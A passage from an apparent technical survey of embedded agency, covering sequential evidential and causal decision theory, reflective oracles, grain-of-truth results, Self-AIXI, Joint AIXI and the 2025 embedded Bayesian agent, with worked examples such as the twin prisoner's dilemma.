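Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set aside the problem of computing a self-model and ask how an agent should use one. Their agent has a model μ in which a hidden state s, such as an infection, influences both its actions and its percepts. A policy π specifies an action for every possible history h. Before choosing its next action a, the agent can estimate the probability of the hidden state in three ways:

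- μ(s | h, a) conditions on the next action.
- μ(s | h, π) conditions on everything the agent will do under its policy for the rest of its life.
- μ(s | h) intervenes on the action, which therefore gives no evidence about s.

EDT thus has two versions when an agent makes a series of choices, whereas CDT has only one because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about earlier percepts.

The rules give different answers in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected, which lowers their utility by 10. Seeing a doctor at the start prevents this loss but lowers utility by 4. An agent that skips the doctor then meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Petting the kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

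An agent that skips the doctor has a 0.4 chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean it is infected. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its probability of infection is 1/21. An agent that conditions on its next action therefore values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29.

| Rule | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of the doctor | Sees the doctor? | Would pet a kitten? |
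|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the next action | −4.29 | −4 | Yes | No |
| Condition on the policy | −3.55 | −4 | No | No |
| Intervene | −4.40 | −4 | Yes | Yes |

The agent that conditions on its policy reasons that it would not pet a kitten, so it is probably healthy and can save the fee.

This result depends on how the model treats the case where no kitten comes. The agent still takes a second action, which has no effect, and the model gives each option probability 0.5. A policy specifies this idle action too, which halves the weight of the no-kitten case. If the policy left the idle action open, the probability of meeting no kitten would be 20/41 instead of 10/31. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.12, and the agent would go to the doctor. The idea of learning from one's policy still holds, but the formula does not quite capture it, because it conditions on the actions that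 the policy leads to as events unfold. An infected agent that meets no kitten therefore counts as having followed a policy of not petting one, even though it never had the chance to. If the agent conditioned on its disposition instead, its probability of infection would be 0.2 and skipping the doctor would be worth −2.

Evidential agents may also refuse free information. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem can look into the opaque box before choosing. An agent that conditions on its next action expects $990,000 if it doesn't look, because it will then take one box. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it expects only $501,000. Conditioning on the policy doesn't help, because although a plan to look and still take one box is worth $990,000 in advance, the agent would abandon it after looking.

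Even the causal agent treats its past actions as evidence. It intervenes on its next action, but after acting, it adds the action to its history and conditions on it. If μ contained a demonstrator's probabilities instead of the agent's own, this conditioning would produce the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Everitt and colleagues assume that μ is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, but admit that it cannot be fully accurate, because it must give every action a positive probability even though the agent's policy is deterministic.

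They conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because CDT does badly in their versions of Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the parasite problem. Neither theory represents the logical link between two agents that run the same code. Both also take μ as given, so the agent still needs a way to obtain accurate beliefs about itself.

### Reflective oracles

A program cannot predict itself by running a full simulation, because the simulation would have to run another simulation, and so on forever. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replace simulation with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question names a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle answers as follows:

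- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave a definite and correct answer, this would be the same kind of contradiction that Bob produces. If a reflective oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

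1. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 1. Then q would be 1, and the program would never output 1.
2. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 0. Then q would be 0, and the program would always output 1.
3. The only remaining possibility is 1 − q = 0.5. The oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

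If the program queried the oracle with a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would return 1 with probability 0.2, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents for a similar reason.

The program can estimate its own output probability to any precision by querying the oracle at many thresholds. But it can never confirm the exact value, because the oracle's answers become random there, so it cannot use that value to contradict the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program at once. Leike and colleagues later showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the oracle's behavior, though it cannot determine how close each guess is. A reflective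 oracle is therefore weaker than the halting oracle in Slepnev's agent.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the actions have expected utilities U₀ and U₁. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. If U₁ is 0.8 and U₀ is 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may give either answer.

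This also works when the utilities depend on other agents that consult the same oracle. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who makes a definite choice will lose if her opponent can predict it, so the oracle's answers must make each player choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle makes the agents play it.

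These agents follow CDT because they calculate U₀ and U₁ by setting their own action and leaving the other programs unchanged. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore both defect, even though each could learn from the oracle what the other will do.

### A grain of truth

A Bayesian player's prior contains a grain of truth if, roughly, it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player in an infinitely repeated game has such a prior and responds optimally to it, they eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Such priors are hard to find because each player's best response depends on her beliefs about the others, and the others' beliefs have to allow for that response.

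Small solutions are easy to find. One example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the set of strategies that cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever, with one strategy for each t, plus the strategy that never defects first. A player who is unsure which of these the other is following has a best response that is also in the set. But if tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is added to the set, the best response may no longer be in it.

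Leike and colleagues construct a much larger set from all the programs that can consult a given reflective oracle:

1. Some of these programs may never produce an output. The oracle's answers nevertheless define a full set of probabilities for each of them.
2. A Bayesian mixture of all the resulting environments is itself an environment in the set, so another program of this kind can compute it.
3. For any environment in the set, some program with the oracle follows an optimal policy, because it can ask the oracle which action is better.

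The agent that responds optimally to the mixture is therefore also a program with access to the oracle. Unlike AIXI, it can include among its hypotheses worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

A grain of truth does not guarantee good choices when the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, one of whom repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the time. Either player could win every time, the first by always choosing heads and the second by choosing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each believes that any departure from its routine will probably lead to zero reward forever, so, as in the five-and-ten problem, neither takes the actions that would correct its beliefs. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and Leike and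 colleagues prove that these agents approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, complete the part of this work that concerns known games. The 2016 paper had stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its agents, but had not proved it or constructed the set of strategies that the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct the set and find a single strategy ζ in it that can stand for complete uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy π in the set there is a constant c above zero such that

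ζ(actions) ≥ c · π(actions), whatever the history.

Players who know the game and expect their opponents to follow ζ then learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium without exploring at random. They don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had claimed they did. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles to agents with more than two actions.

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. The shared oracle resolves the regress of players reasoning about each other by selecting one consistent set of beliefs for everyone. Players with different oracles would have no guarantee that their beliefs are consistent.

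### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by considering all the ways it could act in the future. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced, predicts its future actions instead. Besides a mixture ξ of environments, it has a mixture of policies,

ζ = Σ ω(π) · π, summed over all the policies π it considers,

and it updates the weights ω(π) as it observes its own actions. To evaluate an action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it optimizes only the current step and relies on self-prediction for the rest.

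Catt and colleagues presented a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, this requires ζ's predictions to converge to what the agent does, so Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies it considers. This is another grain-of-truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles.

Even if an agent's policy class contains the agent itself, the agent may not learn how it would behave in situations it avoids. In a simplified version of Rabinowicz's game, a player can stop and get 9, or go on and choose between a move worth 10 and one worth nothing. AIXI goes on, because it plans to choose the 10. If Self-AIXI thinks it only 50% likely that it would choose the 10, it values going on at 5 and stops. It then gets no evidence about what it would have chosen, although it would have chosen the 10.

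*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports, crediting Wyeth, that the original convergence proof relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper's remedy is to add exploration, and the modified agent's performance provably comes close to optimal in the long run. In the game above, exploration would sometimes bring the agent to the last move, where it would usually take the 10 and learn that it does so.

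Self-AIXI still cannot use what it learns about itself to learn about the world. Its prior treats policy and environment as independent, and so do its later beliefs:

P(ν, π | history) ∝ [w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions)] × [ω(π) · π(actions ‖ percepts)].

The first bracket does not depend on the policy, and the second does not depend on the environment. An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about its policy, but does not by itself change the weights of the environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls Self-AIXI a decoupled agent for this reason. Gaifman would approve of this independence for facts that the choice has no bearing on, but the independence also rules out any prior belief that a copy of the agent will act as the agent does.

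### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to remove the separation is to predict actions and percepts with the same hypotheses. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found no detailed analysis of it. They define Joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history, with actions and percepts alternating. The universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all these hypotheses, supplies the agent's beliefs. When Joint AIXI considers an action a after a history h, the weight of hypothesis i is proportional to

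wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a).

The first of Everitt and colleagues' rules is to condition on the next action. This gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned that action a high probability, and the agent uses the new weights to predict the next percept.

Suppose Joint AIXI has only two hypotheses, that it and its copy both cooperate or that both defect, and gives them equal weight. If it assumes that it cooperates, only the first hypothesis remains, so it expects its copy to cooperate. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its copy would still give the copy's cooperation a probability of one half.

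However, Joint AIXI may fail to learn very simple environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment whose percept, 0 or 1, always equals the agent's last action. They use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about binary sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before. For some of these sequences, the probability that the universal distribution gives to the repeated digit keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, no matter how many digits it has seen.

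If an agent's actions follow the first digits of such pairs, the probability that Joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct percepts approaches zero, because it is a product in which infinitely many factors are below some fixed number less than 1. AIXI never assigns the same series a probability lower than the weight it initially gave to the copying environment.

A simplified case shows how predicting actions can spoil the prediction of percepts. Under hypothesis C, which has a weight of 0.99, actions are fair coin tosses and percepts copy them. Hypothesis R, which has a weight of 0.01, specifies the first ten actions exactly. Under R, percepts also copy actions, but the history ends just after the tenth action. Suppose the agent takes those ten actions. C assigned them a probability of 1/1,024, so its weight before rescaling falls to about 0.001, while R's stays at 0.01. Joint AIXI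 is now 91% confident that no further percept will come. AIXI ignores how well each hypothesis predicts the actions, so it would still favor C by 99 to 1.

### Why choosing an action causes the trouble

The standard guarantee for the universal distribution applies when one of its hypotheses generates the data. Joint AIXI's history does not meet this condition, even if its hypotheses can describe the environment, because the agent's own choices make up half of the history.

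Suppose Joint AIXI's beliefs give action 1 a probability of 10%, but action 1 has a slightly higher expected reward than action 0. An agent that sampled its actions from these beliefs would take action 1 in 10% of such cases, as the beliefs predict, but Joint AIXI takes it every time. It finds the best action by calculating with the whole mixture, which is harder than computing any single hypothesis in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about the resulting actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

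Sampling actions from the agent's predictions of itself does not solve the problem, because an agent that did whatever it predicted would have no reason to prefer actions with higher rewards. It would behave like a sequence model that imitates by continuing a record.

The adversary is a strong assumption, and Wyeth and Hutter do not show that Joint AIXI would ever take the sequence of actions in their counterexample. No program can compute that sequence. In the copying environment, the percept is also the reward, so an agent does best by always taking action 1. Its history would then be all ones, which the universal distribution learns easily. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that Joint AIXI learns simple environments whatever actions it takes, but it does not show that Joint AIXI would act badly in any particular environment.

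The failure also depends on the universal distribution giving some probability, at each step, to the history ending. It does this because some of its programs stop. Solomonoff normalization removes this probability by rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized version eventually predicts with near certainty the percepts of any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, including the copying environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. In the counterexample, therefore, the probability that the original version doesn't give to the correct percept must eventually lie almost entirely on the history ending.

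Wyeth and Hutter think normalization is unlikely to also work for environments that involve chance, but the question is open. AIXI learns to predict such environments under the actions it actually takes, so Joint AIXI's guarantee is weaker than AIXI's even after normalization.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that weights each joint hypothesis only by how well it has predicted percepts, given the actions. Within a hypothesis, an action can still be evidence about the next percept. But a hypothesis gains no weight by predicting actions well, so R would not overtake C. The mixture assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI assigns it, so the mixture avoids the failure in the copying environment. Wyeth and Hutter do not develop it into an agent.

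One approach is to change what the hypotheses can compute. An AIXI-like agent whose hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than those hypotheses, so it need not treat its own actions as the work of an adversary. The main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving its own program. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines reflective oracles with conditioning on the next action. The embedded Bayesian agent, from the same year, also drops the assumption that beliefs about oneself are independent of beliefs about the world.

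## Coupled beliefs about self and world: the embedded Bayesian agent of 2025

Joint AIXI can use its own action as evidence about the world, but its hypotheses don't include an agent as powerful as itself. In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which describes an "embedded Bayesian agent" that conditions on its actions in the same way but can also appear in its own hypotheses. Under certain conditions it learns to predict its own behavior along with everything else it observes, and two copies of it can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

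### Universes and the two-step update

The agent's hypotheses are universes. A universe λ assigns a probability to every history of alternating actions and percepts, so it describes both how the agent behaves and how the rest of the world responds. Each universe has a prior weight w(λ), and the agent's beliefs are the weighted mixture ρ.

The agent updates the weights twice in each round. When it takes an action a after a history h, it favors the universes that predicted this action:

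w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

It then observes a percept e and favors the universes that predicted the percept:

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

AIXI skips the update on the action. For the embedded agent, the mixture splits into a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts the percept that follows:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a), summed over all universes λ.

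An action can change this prediction in two ways. It may influence the percept within a universe, and it also changes how likely each universe is.

Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect, and each is one of two types. A cooperative player cooperates 95% of the time and an uncooperative player 5% of the time. The agent, who is one of the players, doesn't know its own type or the other player's, but thinks they probably match.

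| Universe | Weight at first | After the agent cooperates | After the other player also cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 45% | 85.5% | 98.57% |
| Only the agent cooperative | 5% | 9.5% | 0.58% |
| Only the other player cooperative | 5% | 0.5% | 0.58% |
| Neither cooperative | 45% | 4.5% | 0.27% |

Before acting, the agent thinks the other player is 50% likely to cooperate. When the agent conditions on its own cooperation, this probability rises to 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 82.4%, although neither player's action affects the other's in any of the four universes.

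### The embedded best response

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, using the environment model to predict what would follow each action. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy the embedded best response. It is the version of sequential EDT that conditions on the next action.

The calculation covers every possible policy, including those with actions the agent may be sure it won't take. If ρ(a | h) is zero, the environment model's prediction after a is 0/0. The agent's beliefs must therefore contain a grain of uncertainty, meaning that ρ gives every history a probability above zero. Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are random, with any positive weight, is enough to ensure this.

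A full best response requires planning over an infinite future. An agent can reduce the computation by planning only k steps ahead and using its self-model to predict its actions after that. Self-AIXI does this with k = 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a fixed k and a simplicity prior, such an agent may never learn to respond optimally. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the condition for their convergence result holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Planning further ahead as time goes on avoids the problem.

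### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks that the other player's action will match its own with probability c, whichever action it takes. Then:

- cooperating is worth 2c + 0 × (1 − c) = 2c;
- defecting is worth 1 × c + 3 × (1 − c) = 3 − 2c.

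Cooperating is better exactly when 4c > 3, so c must exceed 3/4. An exact copy has c = 1, which makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1. This threshold is much higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem, where the million is so much larger than the thousand that a slight correlation is enough to favor one-boxing.

In the example with four universes, c is 0.824. If the agent cares only about the current round, it values cooperating at about 1.65 and defecting at about 1.35, so it cooperates. Suppose the other player cooperates too. In the next round, the agent thinks the other player is 94.5% likely to cooperate if it cooperates itself and 90.5% likely if it defects. Cooperating is now worth about 1.89 and defecting about 2.81, so it defects. The agent is now nearly sure of both players' types, so one more action would give it very little evidence, much as the tickle defence predicts.

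That agent is wrong about itself, because it chooses by calculation and not according to a fixed type. It also considers only universes in which both actions are always possible. If a universe specifies the agent's action exactly, taking a different action rules that universe out, so the agent's beliefs about the different action come entirely from the remaining universes. Suppose an agent facing a single round gives weight 0.999 to a universe in which both players cooperate and 0.001 to one other universe.

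| The other universe | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players defect | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Both players toss coins | 1.9995 | 2 | Defect |

The agent is 99.9% sure of the same thing in both cases, but its choice depends on where it puts the remaining 0.1% of its probability. The size of that remainder cancels out when the agent calculates the value of defecting, as P(b) did in the malfunction example. A grain of uncertainty gives the agent a defined belief about every action, but does not help make that belief a good one.

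### Convergence and the actions the agent avoids

Let υ be the true universe, which combines the agent's actual policy with its actual environment. The agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if there is a constant C above zero such that

ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every history h.

If so, then with probability 1 the agent's predictions about the whole future, including its own actions, become arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues derive this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem doesn't require the world to stay the same over time, so it allows for other agents that are still learning.

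The condition is harder to check for an embedded agent than for one that has beliefs only about its environment. An embedded agent calculates its policy from its prior, so changing the prior may change the policy, and with it the true universe. If the true universe is missing from the prior, adding it might make a different universe the true one.

The theorem also says nothing about actions the agent never takes. It guarantees accurate predictions along the history that actually occurs, and a deterministic policy gives most other histories a probability of zero. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, both of which pay their face value, and considers two universes:

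- In universe A, with a weight of 0.9, the agent always takes the $5 and gets $5.
- In universe B, with a weight of 0.1, the agent picks notes at random. The $5 note nearly always pays $5 and the $10 note nearly always pays nothing.

Taking the $10 would rule out A and leave the agent with B, so it expects almost nothing from the $10 and takes the $5. Universe A predicts the result perfectly, so the agent becomes more confident in A and takes the $5 again. The grain-of-truth condition holds with C = 0.9, because A gives every history that can occur the right probability. The agent converges to perfect predictions but never takes the $10.

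Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for more exploration. A Bayesian agent already tries actions when it expects to learn something useful from them. The agent in this example expects to learn nothing useful from taking the $10, because universe B is the only one it would still believe in. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling, which forces more exploration, but leave this to later work.

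The theorem is more useful for actions the agent does take. Self-delusion, for example, leads to predictions that turn out wrong, and if the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, experience eventually corrects them.

### Measuring the coupling

If a universe λ gives every history a positive probability, it determines a policy π and an environment ν. Let w(π) be the total weight of all universes with that policy, and w(ν) the total weight of all those with that environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly the agent associates π with ν by

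S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

S is zero if a universe's weight is what it would be if policy and environment were independent. In the example with four universes, each type has a total weight of 0.5. A universe with matching players has S = log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or about 0.85 bits, and one with mismatched players has S = log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or about −2.32 bits. The prior-weighted average is 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much learning one would reveal about the other.

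They call S the degree of functional similarity, because they expect coupling to arise mainly when other agents work in similar ways. For example, two AI systems may be copies of the same base model, organisms may share genes, or agents may have arrived at similar solutions to the same problem. But the formula covers any association, so an agent that expected to meet only its opposites would also have coupled beliefs.

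Coupling also affects how much error the agent can make while it learns. If λ is the true universe, the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most −log w(λ), where error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An agent that gave each policy and each environment the same total weight as this agent does, but treated them as independent, would have the limit −log w(π) − log w(ν). The two limits differ by exactly S.

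| True universe | Limit with coupled beliefs | Limit with independent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players of the same type | 1.15 bits | 2 bits |
| Players of different types | 4.32 bits | 2 bits |

Coupling improves the agent's guarantee if the players are alike and worsens it if they are not. However, Meulemans and colleagues warn that these guarantees are upper limits on error, and that the actual errors may be much smaller. S can even be large in a universe where coupling makes no difference to the agent's predictions.

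For example, suppose there are three policies, and the third tosses a coin at the start and then follows one of the other two. The agent gives weight 1/4 to the first policy in environment 1, 1/4 to the second policy in environment 1, and 1/2 to the third policy in environment 2. Each of these universes has S = 1 bit. But an equal mixture of the first two policies predicts the same actions as the third. The agent's actions are therefore no evidence about the environment, and it makes the same predictions as an agent with independent beliefs.

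A further result shows that the coupled mixture's error, averaged over universes according to the agent's prior, is never larger than the independent mixture's. This result is limited because the prior is the agent's own opinion of which universes are likely, so an agent that wrongly expects to meet its twins also expects to benefit from that belief.

If S is zero for every universe, the agent's beliefs are decoupled. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which learns about its environment only from percepts. So predicting its own actions changes what a fully planning agent does only if it also believes that its policy and its environment are related.

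### Why a simplicity prior couples self and world

Applied to universes, AIXI's preference for hypotheses with short programs produces coupling without any special assumption about twins. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest description. Roughly,

S(λ) ≈ K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ) + a constant.

Suppose the agent runs a program that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment contains another player running the same program. Describing the policy and the environment separately takes about 2,000 bits. A description of the whole universe includes the program only once, plus a few instructions to run it twice, so S is close to 1,000 bits.

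Meulemans and colleagues call this calculation informal, but they prove a similar theorem. The prior couples policies with environments whatever programming language defines simplicity, and S has no upper limit across all possible pairs. The proof uses pairs built for the purpose. A second theorem extends the result to policies and environments that share a subroutine, provided that an observer could recover the subroutine from their behavior.

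This is good evidence that independence is not a neutral assumption. An agent with a simplicity prior would have to alter that prior to keep its beliefs about itself independent of its beliefs about the world. But the theorem does not determine how strongly an agent should couple its beliefs about itself with its beliefs about a particular player, and in the prisoner's dilemma it needs a c above 3/4 to cooperate. A simplicity prior also doesn't specifically favor coupling between similar reasoners. A short program can just as well describe a fault that both makes an agent take an action and spoils the reward.

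### Learning that the other player is a copy

Two embedded agents can learn from experience that they are alike. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, the same two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma above, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other player is an exact copy of itself, and probability 1 − α that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same prior over policies. All the policies are deterministic.

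The players are in fact copies, so they always act alike. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have produced the actions so far. One draw explains both players' actions if they are copies, whereas two separate draws must both happen to produce them. The probability that the other player is a copy is therefore

αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates once the probability that the other player is a copy exceeds one half, which happens when m falls below α / (1 − α).

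Suppose α is 0.2, so m must fall below 0.25. Suppose also that 10% of the prior belongs to policies that defect for as long as the other player does, and that each further round of defection rules out half of the remaining policies.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
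| 3 | 0.213 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

From then on both players cooperate, because m can only fall as the history grows. The prior includes the policy of defecting three times and then cooperating, so the grain-of-truth condition holds. But if α is below about 0.09, m never falls far enough and the players defect forever.

The agents come to trust each other by watching each other defect, so an agent could mistake an unrelated player who always defects for a copy of itself. Such a player would also match the agent's actions for the first three rounds. The agent would then cooperate in the fourth round and get 0 instead of 1. A deterministic copy would have cooperated too, so the mismatch would rule out the copy hypothesis. The agent would defect from then on and lose only one point in total.

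### Equilibria with coupled beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering another action assumes that everyone else's policy would stay the same. Players with coupled beliefs don't assume this, so Meulemans and colleagues define two other kinds of equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for what happens. Suppose each twin believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. Each expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. As ε approaches zero, their predictions become exact, and the limit still specifies what each expects from defecting. Spohn's dependency equilibria use the same kind of limit. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

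Embedded agents whose beliefs contain both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty eventually come close to an equilibrium of this kind in any repeated game where they know their payoffs and see each other's actions. If they also have private information, they approach a version of the equilibrium that allows what they have seen to be correlated.

How much the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium rules out depends on what the players already know. If they know the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, there is no equilibrium in which one cooperates and the other defects, whatever their beliefs, because the cooperator gets 0 and knows it would get at least 1 by defecting. But if the players have to learn their rewards from experience, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Each player only has to believe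 that any departure from its policy would be disastrous. The same is true of ordinary agents, so coupling does not cause this result.

An embedded equilibrium limits these beliefs by giving all the players the same rule for actions that have probability zero. The rule is a probability distribution q over the universes that fit the known relations between the players, such as sharing genes or running the same program. If q contains only universes in which the twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If q instead keeps the other player's policy fixed, the definition becomes that of Nash equilibrium, and only mutual defection qualifies.

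Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria don't match any embedded equilibrium. Embedded agents come close to an embedded equilibrium if they all start with the same mixture ρ.

The definition makes clear what players assume about the actions they avoid, but it does not help them decide what to assume, because the theory takes q as given. Two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem could accept the definition and still choose different distributions for q.

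### The reflective universal inductor

In the example with copies, it is easy to check that the prior contains the agents' actual policy. But an agent that considers every computable universe is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, and Joint AIXI failed for the same reason. Meulemans and colleagues show that giving the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle solves this problem for embedded agents too. They also offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor.

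The inductor is a mixture ρ of programs that write out histories bit by bit. The programs can consult an imaginary device that answers questions about ρ itself, of the form "After history h, is the probability that the next bit is b greater than p?" Like a reflective oracle, the device may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

The definition is circular because the device's answers depend on ρ, and ρ depends on what the programs do with those answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent device exists for every prior of the relevant kind, though they don't know whether a given prior allows only one.

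A program can estimate ρ's probabilities closely enough to plan and act by making queries with several values of p. An agent that does this is itself one of the programs in the mixture, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

If a program might run forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to some output arbitrarily. The reflective universal inductor leaves that probability unassigned, as Solomonoff's original theory does. The tradeoff is that its programs can make only a limited number of queries per output bit, so an agent can approximate infinite planning but never carry it out exactly. All agents that use the same device must also share a prior.

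A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* placed the paper's inductor halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction. Like a logical inductor, it predicts a world that contains its own predictions. But it relies on an uncomputable device, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for logical induction.

### Whether the agent should condition on its action

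Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for having the agent condition on its action instead of treating it as an intervention. Conditioning allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out. It also fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

Neither reason is likely to persuade a causal decision theorist. Someone who cooperates with a cooperating twin gets 2 but would have got 3 by defecting, so the causal theorist regards mutual cooperation as a missed opportunity. The second reason concerns what is easy to build, and Ortega and colleagues had already described a way to train a sequence model to treat its past actions as interventions.

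The causal theorist can also find support in the theory itself. In the universes that Meulemans and colleagues use for repeated games, players choose independently once the history is given. They state that the link between the agent's action and the other player's comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and is not causal. An agent that intervened would predict the next percept with the weights it had before acting:

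ρ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(e | h, a).

In the first round of the example with four universes, this agent thinks the other player is 50% likely to cooperate whatever it does. It values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it defects. Meulemans and colleagues say that an embedded agent acts as if its actions determined which universe it lives in. A causal theorist would accept this description but call it a mistake, since the agent is already in one universe.

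The best reply is Soares and Fallenstein's objection that CDT gives weight to an impossible case in which exact copies act differently. That objection does not justify conditioning in general, because the embedded agent would still take the option worth 5 in the malfunction example.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the theory obtained this kind of coordination from CDT, and another answered that it comes from EDT. A causal agent can reach the same result, but only through a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that assigns probability α to an environment that copies its action. This agent learns to cooperate with its twin if α is above the same threshold as before. It believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, and it observes nothing that contradicts this. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's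 prior is easier to defend, because it is a simple hypothesis that both players are copies of one program, while an environment that copies the agent's moves seems contrived.

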